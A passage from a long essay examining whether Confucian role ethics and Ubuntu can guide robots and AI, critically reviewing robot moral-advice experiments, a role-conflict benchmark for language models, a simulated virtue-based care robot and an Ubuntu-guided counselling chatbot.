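| 2 | Survey, count, message, count, survey | 48 | 0.30 | 3.1 |
| 3 | Count, message, count, survey | 108 | 0.11 | Not tested |
| 4 | Count, message, survey, count | 105 | 15.1 | Not tested |

As in the studies of refusals, a Bayes factor above 1 is evidence for an effect, and one below 1 is evidence against it. The 0.11 in experiment 3 means that the scores were about nine times as probable if the message made no difference as if it did. By a common convention, factors between a third and 3 are inconclusive, those from 3 to 10 are moderate evidence for an effect, and 10 to 30 is strong evidence.

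The probability that the message worked depends on both the Bayes factor and how likely an effect seemed beforehand. In experiment 4, the Bayes factor for role-based advice against no advice was 17.6. Someone who had thought the odds were ten to one against an effect should raise their probability from 9% to about 64%, while someone who had thought it as likely as not should go from 50% to about 95%.

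Experiment 4 also favoured role-based advice over rule-based advice, with a factor of 7.8. In experiment 2, which had only 16 people in each group, attitudes to careful work improved after role-based advice and got worse in the groups given rule-based advice or no advice. The factors favouring role-based advice were 5.2 over rule-based advice and 4.2 over no advice.

The other results were much less encouraging. Across the four experiments, Wen and colleagues report 16 overall tests of whether the message mattered. Two favoured an effect, eight favoured no effect, and six were inconclusive. The researchers acknowledge that with so many tests, some positive findings may be false alarms. They had expected rule-based advice to work better in such a short encounter because they thought role-based advice would need more time.

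Wen and colleagues explained the result of experiment 4 after the fact. Participants took the survey between hearing the robot and counting again, and the researchers suggest that doing so made them reflect on their role, as Confucian self-cultivation requires. Participants in experiment 1 took the survey at the same point without any clear benefit. The researchers reply that these participants had also taken it before the first count, so they may have been working carefully from the start.

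A simpler explanation, which the researchers partly recognise, is that the survey may have worked as a second reminder for the role-based group. Several questions mention "a job I am paid to do", and the role-based message had just called people paid participants. The two messages also differ in more than their ethical theory. The robot mentions helping researchers in the role-based message, but only what people owe in return for payment in the rule-based one. Workers might have tried harder because they liked the idea of helping somebody.

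### Six minutes of reflection

Wen, Kim and colleagues, in *On Further Reflection... Moral Reflections Enhance Robotic Moral Persuasive Capability*, tested the explanation directly. They gave 119 people the same counting task and one of the same two reminders. Half then wrote what they thought of the robot's words, rated how convincing those words were, and explained why. This group had to spend at least three minutes on each of the two stages. The others went straight to the second passage.

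People who did the reflection exercise made 3.6 fewer errors on average in the second passage than in the first, while the others made only 0.2 fewer (Bayes factor for the exercise, 34.8). The benefit of reflection thus appeared again in the new test, but the advantage of role-based wording did not. The choice between role-based and rule-based advice made no apparent difference, and the data were about five times as probable if it had no effect. The exercise also didn't help people more after role-based advice, although the researchers had predicted that it would.

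This experiment had no group that reflected without hearing the robot's reminder, so we can't tell how much the robot contributed. People who spend six minutes writing about whether they should count carefully may well count more carefully afterwards, whoever raised the subject. They may also suspect that someone will check their work. The robot's advice did little on its own, since people who heard it and carried on without reflecting barely improved.

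The written answers don't clearly show that role-based language makes people reflect more. People tended to repeat the robot's vocabulary, using more words about roles after the role-based message and more words about norms after the rule-based one. They wrote more after the rule-based message, and may also have used more verbs such as "think". Wen and colleagues conclude that role-based advice was slightly better at encouraging *moral* reflection, but that conclusion rests mostly on how often people used words about roles, which the robot had just used itself.

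In *Robots in the moral loop*, a later study of AI advisers in military decisions, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) also advise designers to rely on people's own reflection. They advise against assuming that isolated prompts from an AI will change people's moral priorities for long.

### Cheating at dice

The same team also studied a situation in which following the robot's advice costs workers money rather than the effort of counting carefully. In *Robots as Moral Advisors*, Kim, Wen and colleagues asked American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to roll a virtual die and report the first number. A one paid 10 cents, each higher number up to five paid 20 cents more than the one before, and a six paid nothing. The researchers could not see the rolls, so anyone could claim a five and collect 90 cents.

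In the rule-based version, Nao told people on video that cheating to maximise their bonus was "morally wrong behavior". In the identity-based version, it told them cheating "will make you a cheater". In the role-based version, it said a good member of the Mechanical Turk community would not cheat at the expense of other workers. Each number should come up in about 17% of honest reports, so the researchers could estimate how much each group cheated without knowing who had cheated.

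| Robot's advice | Claimed a five (90 cents) | Claimed a six (nothing) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 51 (35%) | 5 of 51 (10%) |
| Rule-based | 20 of 53 (38%) | 3 of 53 (6%) |
| Identity-based | 23 of 48 (48%) | 2 of 48 (4%) |
| Role-based | 20 of 47 (43%) | 2 of 47 (4%) |

People cheated in every group. Those who received no advice seemed slightly more honest than the rest, but the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues saw preliminary evidence for the rule-based advice, because that group claimed fewer fives than the other two advice groups. This evidence is weak, since the rule-based group did no better than people who received no advice.

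The group without advice also heard something close to a moral appeal, because the robot told everyone that they shared a pot of 90 cents with the next participant and that cheating would leave that person with less. The role-based advice largely repeated this point, so it may have had little additional effect.

In a larger study, Kim, Wen and colleagues (2021) recorded each person's actual roll to identify who cheated. They also compared the robot with a human adviser who gave the same advice on video. They divided the 663 participants among eight groups. None of the robot's advice reduced cheating. When the human gave the role-based advice, the odds of cheating were 0.38 times those with no advice.

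This is the best-known result in favour of the Confucian wording, but it is fragile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.95, so the data are compatible with a large reduction in the odds of cheating or a very small one. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the advice had no effect, was .0465, just under the usual threshold of .05. But the human gave three kinds of advice, and a strict correction for three comparisons would lower the threshold to about .017. The effect was significant for the human and not for the robot, but showing that the human was more persuasive would take a direct comparison of the two effects.

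If the difference is real, a Confucian might explain it by saying that people listen to fellow members of their community, and a robot is not a member. However, the human in the videos was introduced as a research assistant, so he or she did not belong to the community of workers either.

To try to make the robot more persuasive, Kim, Wen and colleagues (2023) then ran three studies with 1,693 participants, published as *Can robot advisers encourage honesty?* (2024). They again compared rule-based, identity-based and role-based advice with no advice, and found that none of it reduced cheating. Introducing the robot as having moral capacity did not help. The number of participants makes this result harder to dismiss than the earlier failures.

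Kim and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that people who saw more moral capacity in the robot were more likely to cheat. They suggest that this was reactance, the tendency to resist when one feels pushed. People may find a robot's lecture more irritating if the robot seems to mean it. But this finding is a correlation and may have other explanations. For example, someone who feels judged after cheating might then credit the robot with more moral capacity.

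If reactance is the right explanation, it weakens the Confucian case for rebukes from robots. That case assumes people will feel ashamed because they treat the robot as a moral agent, but treating it that way would make some of them defiant.

A robot may still discourage cheating without giving advice. In a thesis at a Portuguese university, Petisca found that a robot that only looked at people inhibited cheating, while one that made small talk did not. The looking robot presumably made people feel watched. That might satisfy a shop owner but not a Confucian, because a person who is honest only when watched has not become a better person.

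### Giving away lottery tickets

The strongest evidence for role-based advice from a robot comes from a laboratory experiment. In *The impact of different ethical frameworks underlying a robot's advice*, Kim, Wen and colleagues analysed the behaviour of 61 students at George Mason University in Virginia. Each student spent about 15 minutes copying invoices and earned nine lottery tickets for a chance to win a $50 gift card. The student then sat opposite Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot, which described a real campaign to help students at the university with money or health problems. Pepper told everyone the decision to donate was entirely theirs, then gave one of two pieces of advice.

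When Pepper gave rule-based advice, it said that every human is obliged to act on moral principles, and that the principle here is to help people in need. When it gave role-based advice, it reminded the student that she belonged to the community of "Patriots", as the university's students are called. It said that a friend, or a friend of a friend, might need help, and that a morally responsible friend would donate. Then it lowered its head and appeared to switch itself off, so that she could decide in private.

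The median gift was seven tickets after the role-based advice and four after the rule-based advice, but the medians make the gap look larger than it was. The published test statistic implies that if we picked one student at random from each group, the one who heard the role-based advice would have given more about 62% of the time, counting ties as half. If the type of advice made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

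The p-value was .048 on a one-tailed test, which detects a difference only in the direction the researchers predicted. The test is legitimate because they made that prediction in advance. A two-tailed test, which could also detect whether the rule-based advice worked better, would give a p-value of roughly .096, above the usual .05 threshold. A few students deciding differently could have changed the result.

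The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the role-based advice made students more generous or the rule-based advice made them less generous. Kim and colleagues suspect that the rule-based advice did some harm. They had expected students who felt closer to other students to give more tickets, but among those who heard the rule-based advice, students who reported feeling closer tended to give fewer (a correlation of −0.61). There was no such pattern after the role-based advice.

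Their explanation, which they call speculative, is that students who had given little felt guilty and made up for it by claiming to be close to the others. This is possible because the question about closeness came after the donation. But the explanation doesn't account for why students who gave little after the role-based advice felt no need to do the same.

Even if the role-based advice raised donations, its appeal to roles may not be the reason. Only the role-based version mentions the university, the nickname and the possibility that the money will help a friend. Fund-raisers know that people give more readily to their own group, whatever ethical theory they hold. A fairer test would put the same details into the rule-based advice, for example by saying it is right to help a fellow Patriot in need. If both versions then raised the same amount, the Confucian appeal to roles would not explain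 the original difference.

Kim and colleagues recognise part of this problem. All the donations went to students at the participants' own university, and the researchers warn that in other settings role-based advice might encourage people to favour their own group. If Pepper had asked for help for students at another college, reminding a participant that she is a Patriot might have made her keep her tickets, whereas the principle of helping people in need applies equally to outsiders. The case of the household robot and the injured cyclist raises the same difficulty, except that here the listener makes the choice.

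### Why the results differ

The three tasks differ in so many ways at once that nobody can say which difference mattered.

| | Counting | Dice | Tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of following the advice | Effort | Up to 90 cents | A chance of a gift card |
| Robot | On video | On video in 2021 | In the room |
| Role in the advice | Paid research participant | Member of an online marketplace | Student and friend |
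| Length of the role-based advice | Two sentences | One sentence | A long paragraph |
| Group without advice | In the first four experiments | Yes | No |

The effect of a robot's advice probably depends a good deal on the kind of choice. Someone who claims a five after rolling a two already knows that this is dishonest, so the robot tells him nothing new. A student who has just heard of a campaign for the first time may not have decided what to do about it, so advice can influence the decision. Research on moral dilemmas fits this suggestion. In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff gave people advice from an AI and from a human at the same time. When the two disagreed, people went by what the advice said and how helpful they found it, rather than who had given it. In the dice game, by contrast, only a human's advice had any detectable effect. But unlike someone facing a dilemma,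 a person tempted by 90 cents mostly wants the money rather than guidance on what to do.

The kind of role may matter too. A "student at George Mason" holds that role for years and shares it with people she knows, while a "member of the Mechanical Turk community" works alone at a screen among strangers. Confucian role ethics takes duties to grow out of actual relationships, which gives a reason to expect weaker results with the Mechanical Turk role. But the advice to be a good research participant appeared to work in experiment 4, even though that relationship lasted only a few minutes.

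The researchers came up with nearly all of these explanations after seeing the results. They had not expected role-based advice to do better at counting, moral capacity to go with more cheating, or closeness to go with smaller gifts. To their credit, they tested the explanation about reflection in a new experiment, where half of it failed. That is a good reason not to rely on the others, even though they sound plausible, until they are tested too.

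Kim and colleagues introduce the donation study by citing the counting study as evidence that role-based advice improved people's performance, which makes an uncertain result sound firmer than it was. The advice improved performance in one of four experiments, when a survey happened to follow it.

### Other countries and Ubuntu

The participants in the four counting experiments, the first dice study and the donation study were all from the United States. Wen and colleagues suggest that East Asians may respond more strongly to role-based advice because Confucian ideas are familiar to them, but also that Americans may reflect more deeply on such advice because it is unfamiliar. These suggestions could explain a stronger effect in either group, so researchers comparing the two should commit to one prediction before they collect the data.

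The first dice study included a rough substitute for such a comparison. Kim and colleagues measured how much each American participant valued the group over the individual, and expected role-based advice to work better on those who valued the group more. They found no evidence that it did. This is weak evidence about Korea or China, where people's roles differ as well as their values, but it counts against the simple idea that collectivists will listen to a robot that talks about roles.

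The advice may also not be very Confucian. An American scout leader might say "A good community member would not cheat." None of the published wording mentions *li*, a parent or a teacher, or uses *shu*, which involves reasoning from one's own dislikes. If East Asian participants responded differently to the advice, familiarity with Confucius would be only one of many possible reasons.

Pepper's role-based advice comes fairly close to Ubuntu, though the experiments were not designed to test it. In classical Confucianism, a friend is a particular person one knows. Pepper asked students to treat thousands of strangers as friends because they all belonged to one community, which sounds more like what Metz calls sharing an identity. The larger gifts, whatever produced them, support Ubuntu about as well as they support Confucianism.

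A proper test of Ubuntu would need more than new wording. On Coeckelbergh's account, a robot should get its goals from the group, so the students would have to decide beforehand what Pepper should ask for. Researchers could then compare this with the same request from a robot whose goals came from the university administration. They would also have to look for effects on the whole group that a box of lottery tickets can't show, such as whether students spent more time with one another over the following months.

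### Persuasion and the robot's own decisions

In these experiments, Nao recited recorded lines on video and Pepper ran a prepared program. Neither robot made a moral decision, so the failures in the dice experiments and the larger gifts don't show whether a robot could use roles to decide what to do.

The experiments also measured effects within minutes, whereas Confucians hold that people improve through years of practice. Wen and colleagues quote a passage in which Confucius compares this practice to building a mountain, where stopping one basket short means failing (*Analects* 9.19). Testing whether robots can help people improve in this way would require following people who lived or worked with one for a long time and observing how they behaved when it wasn't there.

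Persuasive robots can also be misused. Wen and colleagues warn that companies might use them to make employees overwork, and their own robot urged people on low pay to work more carefully. They defend this by saying that the workers already valued doing the job well. That defence would not apply to the robot in the hearing-aid shop. If role-based advice does get people to spend more, that robot could tell a customer's son that a good son would buy his mother the most expensive model.

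## Can these traditions serve as specifications for machines?

Unlike Nao and Pepper, a robot that makes its own moral decisions needs a specification, a statement of required behaviour precise enough to build and test the robot against. Nobody designed *zhong*, *shu* or Ubuntu for this purpose. An engineer would want to know how much to add before a robot could follow them, and whether the result would still be Confucian or Ubuntu in more than name.

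### What a specification must supply

A moral specification for a machine needs inputs the machine can observe, an order of priority, and a test for violations. The specification for a lift door has all three. If anything breaks the light beam, the door reopens, even if someone is pressing the button to close it. The door can detect both the beam and the button, the rule gives the beam priority, and an inspector can check for violations by putting a hand in the doorway.

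| | Confucian care robot | Ubuntu household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs it can observe | Who is a patient, nurse or visitor, once someone has registered them; what the patient says she dislikes | Who eats, talks and makes plans with whom |
| Inputs it cannot observe | Whether the patient is becoming a better person | Whether people help one another for each other's sake |
| Order of priority | Unclear in Liu's rules | No very unfriendly means; nothing exact below that |
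| Test for violations | Compare its conduct with a list of a carer's duties | Count how often people meet before and after it arrives |

Both tests are much weaker than the inspector's hand test. The care robot could perform every duty on the list and still not notice that the patient is frightened. In the Ubuntu household, the count would also rise if a daughter started visiting twice as often to quarrel with her brother about the robot.

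Other moral theories need additions too. A machine can't apply "cause the least harm" until someone defines harm and decides how far ahead to look. But virtues have a particularly bad reputation among engineers. The survey *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reports complaints that virtue ethics is very difficult to implement, that people don't agree on the virtues, and that the theory gives little specific guidance. Confucian roles help somewhat with the last complaint, since "carer" suggests more definite duties than "kindness" does.

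Birhane (2021) raises a more basic problem with the inputs. In *Automating Ambiguity*, she argues that nobody can predict complex human behaviour precisely, even in principle, and that machines that try reduce ambiguous situations to a single representation. A robot that works out what a patient would most dislike is making this kind of prediction. Often it could ask her instead, which is a good reason to prefer designs that ask. But it can't ask an unconscious patient, and a patient with dementia may change her answer from hour to hour.

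### When roles collide

Suppose a school robot both tutors pupils and records attendance. A girl tells it that she missed two mornings to look after her sick brother, and asks it not to tell anyone. A tutor might agree, but an attendance officer probably can't. The limits of a role are also unclear, since good teachers disagree about how far a pupil's home life is their business.

Designers can separate roles that people can't always separate. A woman who becomes a doctor is still a daughter, but the school can avoid the conflict between tutor and attendance officer by buying a robot for each job. The tutor robot must still decide whether its duties extend to the sick brother.

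The usual answer is human oversight, where the robot passes hard cases to a person. This is sensible when the robot can recognise a hard case and somebody has time to deal with it. Here, however, the robot would have to tell a teacher the girl's secret to ask whether to keep it. The teacher would also need some idea of what a tutor owes a pupil, which oversight does not provide.

Language models already give people advice about conflicts like this. *RoleConflictBench* (Shin, Song et al., 2025) tested ten models on 13,914 short stories, each of which set two roles against each other, such as grandfather and police officer. The researchers used 65 roles and gave each side one of three levels of urgency. The model had to say which role the narrator should put first. Reasonable people disagree about which role matters more, so the researchers used urgency as the standard. Three people judged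 which situation was more urgent in a sample of 300 stories, and their majority verdict matched the researchers' labels 98% of the time.

For each pair of roles, the researchers calculated how often a model chose the first role when it was more urgent, equally urgent and less urgent. A model that went only by urgency would do so 100%, 50% and 0% of the time. The score adds up the squared distances from these figures, averages them over all pairs, and multiplies by 100, so lower is better. Tossing a coin gives

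(0.5 − 1)² + (0.5 − 0.5)² + (0.5 − 0)² = 0.5

or a score of 50. All ten models scored between 72 and 86, and Shin and colleagues conclude that they did worse than chance.

That conclusion understates how much urgency affected the models' choices. A hypothetical model could follow urgency for half of the pairs, always pick its favoured role for the other half, and break every tie in favour of that role. It would score 75, about the same as the real models, yet it would choose the more urgent role in three quarters of the stories where urgency differed, compared with half for random choice. The researchers also found that greater urgency made a model somewhat more likely to choose a role. The formula also penalises any consistent way of breaking ties, so a model that always put the more urgent need first and used roles only to break ties would score 25 instead of a perfect 0.

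The models' role preferences are more worrying than their scores. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 that the person asking was a man, family roles rose from 16.3% to 26.7% of its overall preference, but they rose only to 18.6% for a woman, although the stories were the same. Within the family, GPT-4.1 gave female roles such as mother less priority than male or neutral ones, even when the duties were identical. The models in the study are now well behind the strongest ones, so the figures may have changed. But they show that if a designer writes "follow your role" without specifying which roles take priority, the machine may already have an order of priority that nobody chose.

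A Confucian version of this test would be harder to write. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that in some cultures a duty such as filial piety may legitimately outweigh urgency. Someone would have to decide how much urgency such a duty can outweigh before marking any answer wrong, and Confucian robot ethics does not yet have an order of priority that settles this.

### Who assigns the role?

People grow into most of their roles, but a robot gets its role from a manufacturer or an owner. The robot in the hearing-aid shop could therefore be loyal to its role and still serve the shop at the customer's expense.

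Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, describe relationships with AI as "layered", because the company that provides an AI companion or tutor is also involved. They compare this to a nanny's bond with a child, which also depends on her employment contract with the parents. But the parents care about the child for the child's own sake, and if they had to let the nanny go, they would try to prepare the child for it. A company has no such concern for its users unless that concern is profitable, and it can alter or switch off the companion whenever it likes.

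The regulation of human professions offers a partial remedy. A hospital employs its doctors, but medical councils and courts decide much of what those doctors owe their patients. An outside body could likewise set duties for robot tutors and carers, and owners could add to those duties but not remove any. This would deal with the shop robot if the outside body had the power to inspect it. It would work less well for a model that someone runs on a home computer, because the user is free from the company but can also create a "friend" whose only duty is to agree with him.

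Earp and colleagues also offer something close to a general format for writing down a role. They describe each kind of relationship by how strongly people expect or forbid four functions in it:

- care, or helping according to need without keeping count
- transaction, or giving in return for something
- hierarchy, or one party having authority over the other
- mating

People expect a parent to care for and have authority over a child, and absolutely forbid sex between the two. A boss has authority too, but the relationship is mainly a transaction. These different expectations explain why the same reply can be right from one machine and wrong from another. If a user says he has nobody to talk to and a chatbot answers that it can't discuss his personal life, the reply is understandable from a maths tutor but looks like a fault in an app that screens people for mental health problems.

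In earlier surveys of Americans, such profiles predicted people's moral judgments better than how closely related the two parties were or how close they felt. But the profiles record what people expect, and Earp and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the expectations right. In the village where daughters leave school at fourteen, an accurate profile of "daughter" would include leaving school. A robot would also need different profiles of "neighbour" in different places, since neighbours in a farming community may look after each other without keeping count, while those in a block of flats may owe each other very little.

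The paper is a proposal, and its authors, who include Coeckelbergh, Friedman, Nyholm and Puzio, did not build a machine that follows the profiles.

### Whom does the community leave out?

The group that sets an Ubuntu robot's goals may silence some of its own members and ignore everyone outside it. Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024), who favour Ubuntu, admit the first danger in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models*, noting that concern for communal welfare has sometimes restricted the rights of individuals in kinship groups.

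Like Coeckelbergh, they propose participation as the remedy. They say developers should treat communities as equal partners, recruit trusted members to represent the others, and make group decisions with simple methods such as "dot voting", in which people put stickers next to the options they prefer. Smart and colleagues warn developers to watch for power differences and to allow time for trust to grow.

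Participation would catch many mistakes that an engineer in another country would miss, but it protects minorities less well. The elder whom everyone trusts may be the person a young woman most needs protection from, and she is unlikely to contradict him in front of the engineers. Private interviews would help her speak, but if nine relatives want the household robot to report where she goes, she would still be outvoted.

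Smart and colleagues also defend a right of refusal for communities that don't want outsiders to collect their language. The same right could belong to individuals. The young woman could then forbid the robot to report on her, whatever the others had decided. But one person could also stop the robot from doing something that everybody else needs, so it seems reasonable to limit the veto to matters that mainly concern the person using it, such as her own movements.

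Neither remedy helps people who never attend the meeting, such as the injured cyclist in the street. They need protections that no vote can remove, and Metz's version of Ubuntu grounds these in their dignity. An engineer could build them in as hard constraints and let the community choose the remaining settings. But then most of the protection would come from constraints set outside the vote, and participation would mostly decide minor matters, such as who gets the first cup of coffee.

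### Which reading goes into the machine?

Sung's and Liu's readings of *zhong* would lead to different programs, as would Menkiti's and Gyekye's ideas of a person. A builder who doesn't choose among such readings can end up with a very rough one. *PICACO* (2025), which presents a method for getting language models to follow several values at once, represents Confucianism with a starting instruction that responses should "reflect the values of Benevolence, Conformity, Tradition, and Security." These values come from a standard list in psychology, and the instruction mentions neither roles nor *shu*. Including conformity also fits poorly with the Confucian ideal of a minister who remonstrates with his ruler.

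Disagreement among scholars isn't a serious obstacle in itself, because engineers need only a stated meaning of *zhong* that others can criticise, not the true one. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes this view. It explores how agents that learn from rewards could acquire role obligations inspired by *ren*, and it recommends that tests of such agents make their value choices explicit, because communities understand these ideas differently. It proposes this as a direction for research and doesn't report building a Confucian agent.

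Another response is ethical pluralism, which means using several theories together. Zhu's group came to see role ethics as a complement to rules, and *PRISM* (2025), a proposed framework for AI, also gives Confucian duties "legitimate weight" alongside avoiding harm and being fair. This protects a robot's users from the worst mistakes of any one theory. But the old woman who hid her fall would gain little from it, because the theories disagreed about what her robot should do. Someone must decide how much weight each theory gets, and in close cases those weights determine the answer. Pluralism is most useful when the robot acts alone only where the theories agree and asks a person where they don't.

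### A robot with an adjustable character

Many philosophers would say that a virtue stops being a virtue once someone turns it into a rule. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) accept much of this, calling virtue ethics "imprecise and uncodifiable", but still program a care robot inspired by it. They mention Confucianism only as one of several traditions that share a focus on virtue, so their work tests the virtue-based approach in general.

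The robot was tested only in a computer simulation, in which it reminds an old woman to take her medicine. She postpones the reminder once, then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that she hasn't taken the medicine. It can then call a care worker, leave a note for one to read later in the week, or remind her again.

The program starts with two rules. It must obey the resident, and it must report her if she acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine. It can bend a rule when similar past cases support doing so and the action fits the robot's "character". An elder-care practitioner with more than ten years' experience judged those cases, standing in for the virtuous person whose example a learner would follow. The character consists of three settings, for the resident's autonomy, her wellbeing and the robot's tolerance for risk.

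The settings are exact. Each action gets a score for autonomy, from 1 for obeying the resident to −1 for physically restraining her. Making a note scores 0.5 and calling the care worker −0.7. Suppose the past cases count against a call because it would infringe her autonomy. The program then rules the call out if its score is lower than

(*C* − 10) / 10

where *C* is the robot's setting for autonomy. At a setting of 3 the limit is −0.7, so the robot may still call. At 4 the limit is −0.6, so it may not.

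Ramanayake and Nallur compared four characters in six situations. In all of them, the resident kept acknowledging the reminders but never took the medicine. The table gives three of the six situations.

| Character | Painkiller, no earlier doses missed | Painkiller, two doses missed | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy first, avoids risk | Keeps reminding her | Keeps reminding her | Calls at once |
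| Autonomy first, accepts risk | Reminds her twice more, then makes a note | Reminds her once more, then makes a note | Calls at once |
| Balanced | Reminds her twice more, then makes a note | Keeps reminding her | Calls at once |
| Wellbeing first, accepts risk | Reminds her again, then calls | Calls at once | Calls at once |

Two ethicists rated every robot in every situation from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable), and 47 of their 48 ratings were 3 or higher. The exception was a 2 for the balanced robot that kept reminding the woman about her painkiller. The high ratings are weaker evidence that the robots acted rightly than they seem, because the ethicists took each robot's character and rules into account. One ethicist marked down two robots for calling the care worker because he or she expected robots designed to favor autonomy to overrule the experts, which is a judgment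 about consistency as much as about right and wrong. No old person has used the robot, and Ramanayake and Nallur say that this version is not fit for real use.

The design meets the requirements of a specification. The robot can observe its inputs, the program determines which consideration takes priority, and it logs the broken rules and past cases behind each decision so that someone can check them. But the engineers chose the scores, and the wisdom came from a single practitioner.

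It is much less clear that the three settings amount to a character. A good carer may be strict with a patient about painkillers, because pain keeps her from walking, but relaxed about her blood pressure tablets after talking to her doctor. Ramanayake and Nallur concede that no combination of their settings would produce this pattern, because a robot strict enough to call immediately about a painkiller would be at least as strict about anything more important. They think a different way of representing character could solve the problem, but the carer can treat the two medicines differently without one because she knows the patient.

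A defender can fairly reply that an artificial moral agent only has to act well, since a robot that never misses an insulin dose is worth having whether or not it is virtuous. By that standard, a buyer should judge the robot as a reliable medicine reminder. Calling it virtuous or Confucian would suggest that it understands the patient, which it doesn't.

The design also leaves out the robot's role. An engineer could add it by making the settings depend on the role, for example by giving autonomy more weight if the resident hired the robot than if her daughter did. This would be easy to program, but it would bring back the problem of who assigns the role.

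### An Ubuntu counsellor

*An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues, 2026) describes Karabo, a chatbot with Ubuntu norms that South African researchers built to help people with depression and anxiety. It uses cognitive behavioural therapy, in which clients learn to question unhelpful thoughts and return to activities that do them good. A conventional therapist might ask what evidence a client has for a thought, and Karabo also asks how the client's family might see the situation. It suggests taking part in community life or prayer where another programme might suggest a hobby.

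The researchers cut an existing collection of about 31,000 artificial therapy sessions down to 5,711 short exchanges. They had an OpenAI language model rewrite the counsellor's lines in five steps, adding Ubuntu, simplifying the English, replacing clinical words such as "depression", and inserting Bible verses and African proverbs. The program drew each proverb at random from a list of 100 and used the model to check whether it suited the conversation. The researchers used the results to further train GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

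Forane and colleagues report that their chatbot, Karabo, holds empathetic conversations that suit both the therapy and the culture. Three psychologists rated samples of the training data, and one of them helped write the fictional clients that the researchers used to test the finished chatbot. Software scored Karabo's replies for naturalness, coherence and clarity, and the researchers judged its therapeutic technique and word choice. No real clients took part, so the study can't show that Karabo helps anyone, or that South Africans recognise Ubuntu in its replies.

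The paper also shows how easily a tradition can change when it is built into a machine. It defines Ubuntu by three Cs: connectedness, competency and consciousness. But when it describes how Ubuntu was added to the data, it explains the three Cs as control, commitment and challenge, a formula for personal resilience that has little to do with community. The printed instructions for Karabo also have "contentedness" instead of "connectedness". These may be errors in the write-up. Still, a chatbot trained on the wrong three Cs could sound just as natural and coherent, so the mistake wouldn't show up in the software scores.

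Karabo is also instructed to assume, if appropriate, that the user is Christian, because most South Africans are. This assumption is a small example of a community leaving people out. A Muslim user could correct it, but someone in distress shouldn't have to. The question about the family's view could do more harm. It may help a man who wrongly believes that his relatives despise him, but a woman whose husband beats her doesn't need to consider how he sees the situation. A specification would have to list such exceptions, and a test would have to include clients like her.

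*Evaluating LLMs for Career Guidance* (2025) offers part of an Ubuntu test for language models. It compares the computing skills that models recommend to students in ten African countries, and uses collective well-being, community involvement and relational success as criteria for judging their advice. To turn these criteria into a benchmark, someone would have to decide how to score advice that is good for the student but bad for the people around her, such as a recommendation to take a well-paid job abroad.

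### Borrowing from a culture

Coeckelbergh worried about appropriating African thought. Smart and colleagues point out that people in computing mostly know "Ubuntu" as the name of a Linux-based operating system, and they contrast this "tech sloganeering" with the idea's cultural and historical depth. The name harms nobody directly, but it shows that a word can become famous in an industry that has hardly considered its meaning. A company could likewise sell an "Ubuntu robot" without considering what the word means.

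Confucian ideas have spread across East Asia for many centuries. If engineers refused to borrow from either tradition for fear of getting it wrong, robots would go on following Western ones, which would be worse.

Having insiders do the work helps, but it doesn't solve everything. Karabo's makers work at South African universities, yet they acknowledge that the model they used to add Ubuntu learned about it from mostly Western texts. They used the model because large collections of African counselling conversations don't yet exist.

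Collecting such conversations could exploit people in a different way. Smart and colleagues want communities to control the data they provide, and cite the Māori of New Zealand, who expect anyone using Māori data to follow Māori standards. *The African Languages Lab* (2025), a project that builds language technology for African languages, applies Ubuntu to how it is run, which it describes in terms of inclusivity, interdependence and openness. This avoids the difficulty of writing Ubuntu into a program. But openness can weaken communities' control of their data, because a company on another continent can use freely shared data to make products it sells.

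Birhane observes that when automated systems fail, people at the margins of society are harmed the most, while the large companies and elite universities that build the systems gain the most. This suggests a practical way to tell borrowing from exploitation. If a firm trains an automated counsellor on conversations from a South African township, the people there should share in the income, be able to withdraw their words, and have somewhere to complain when it gives bad advice.
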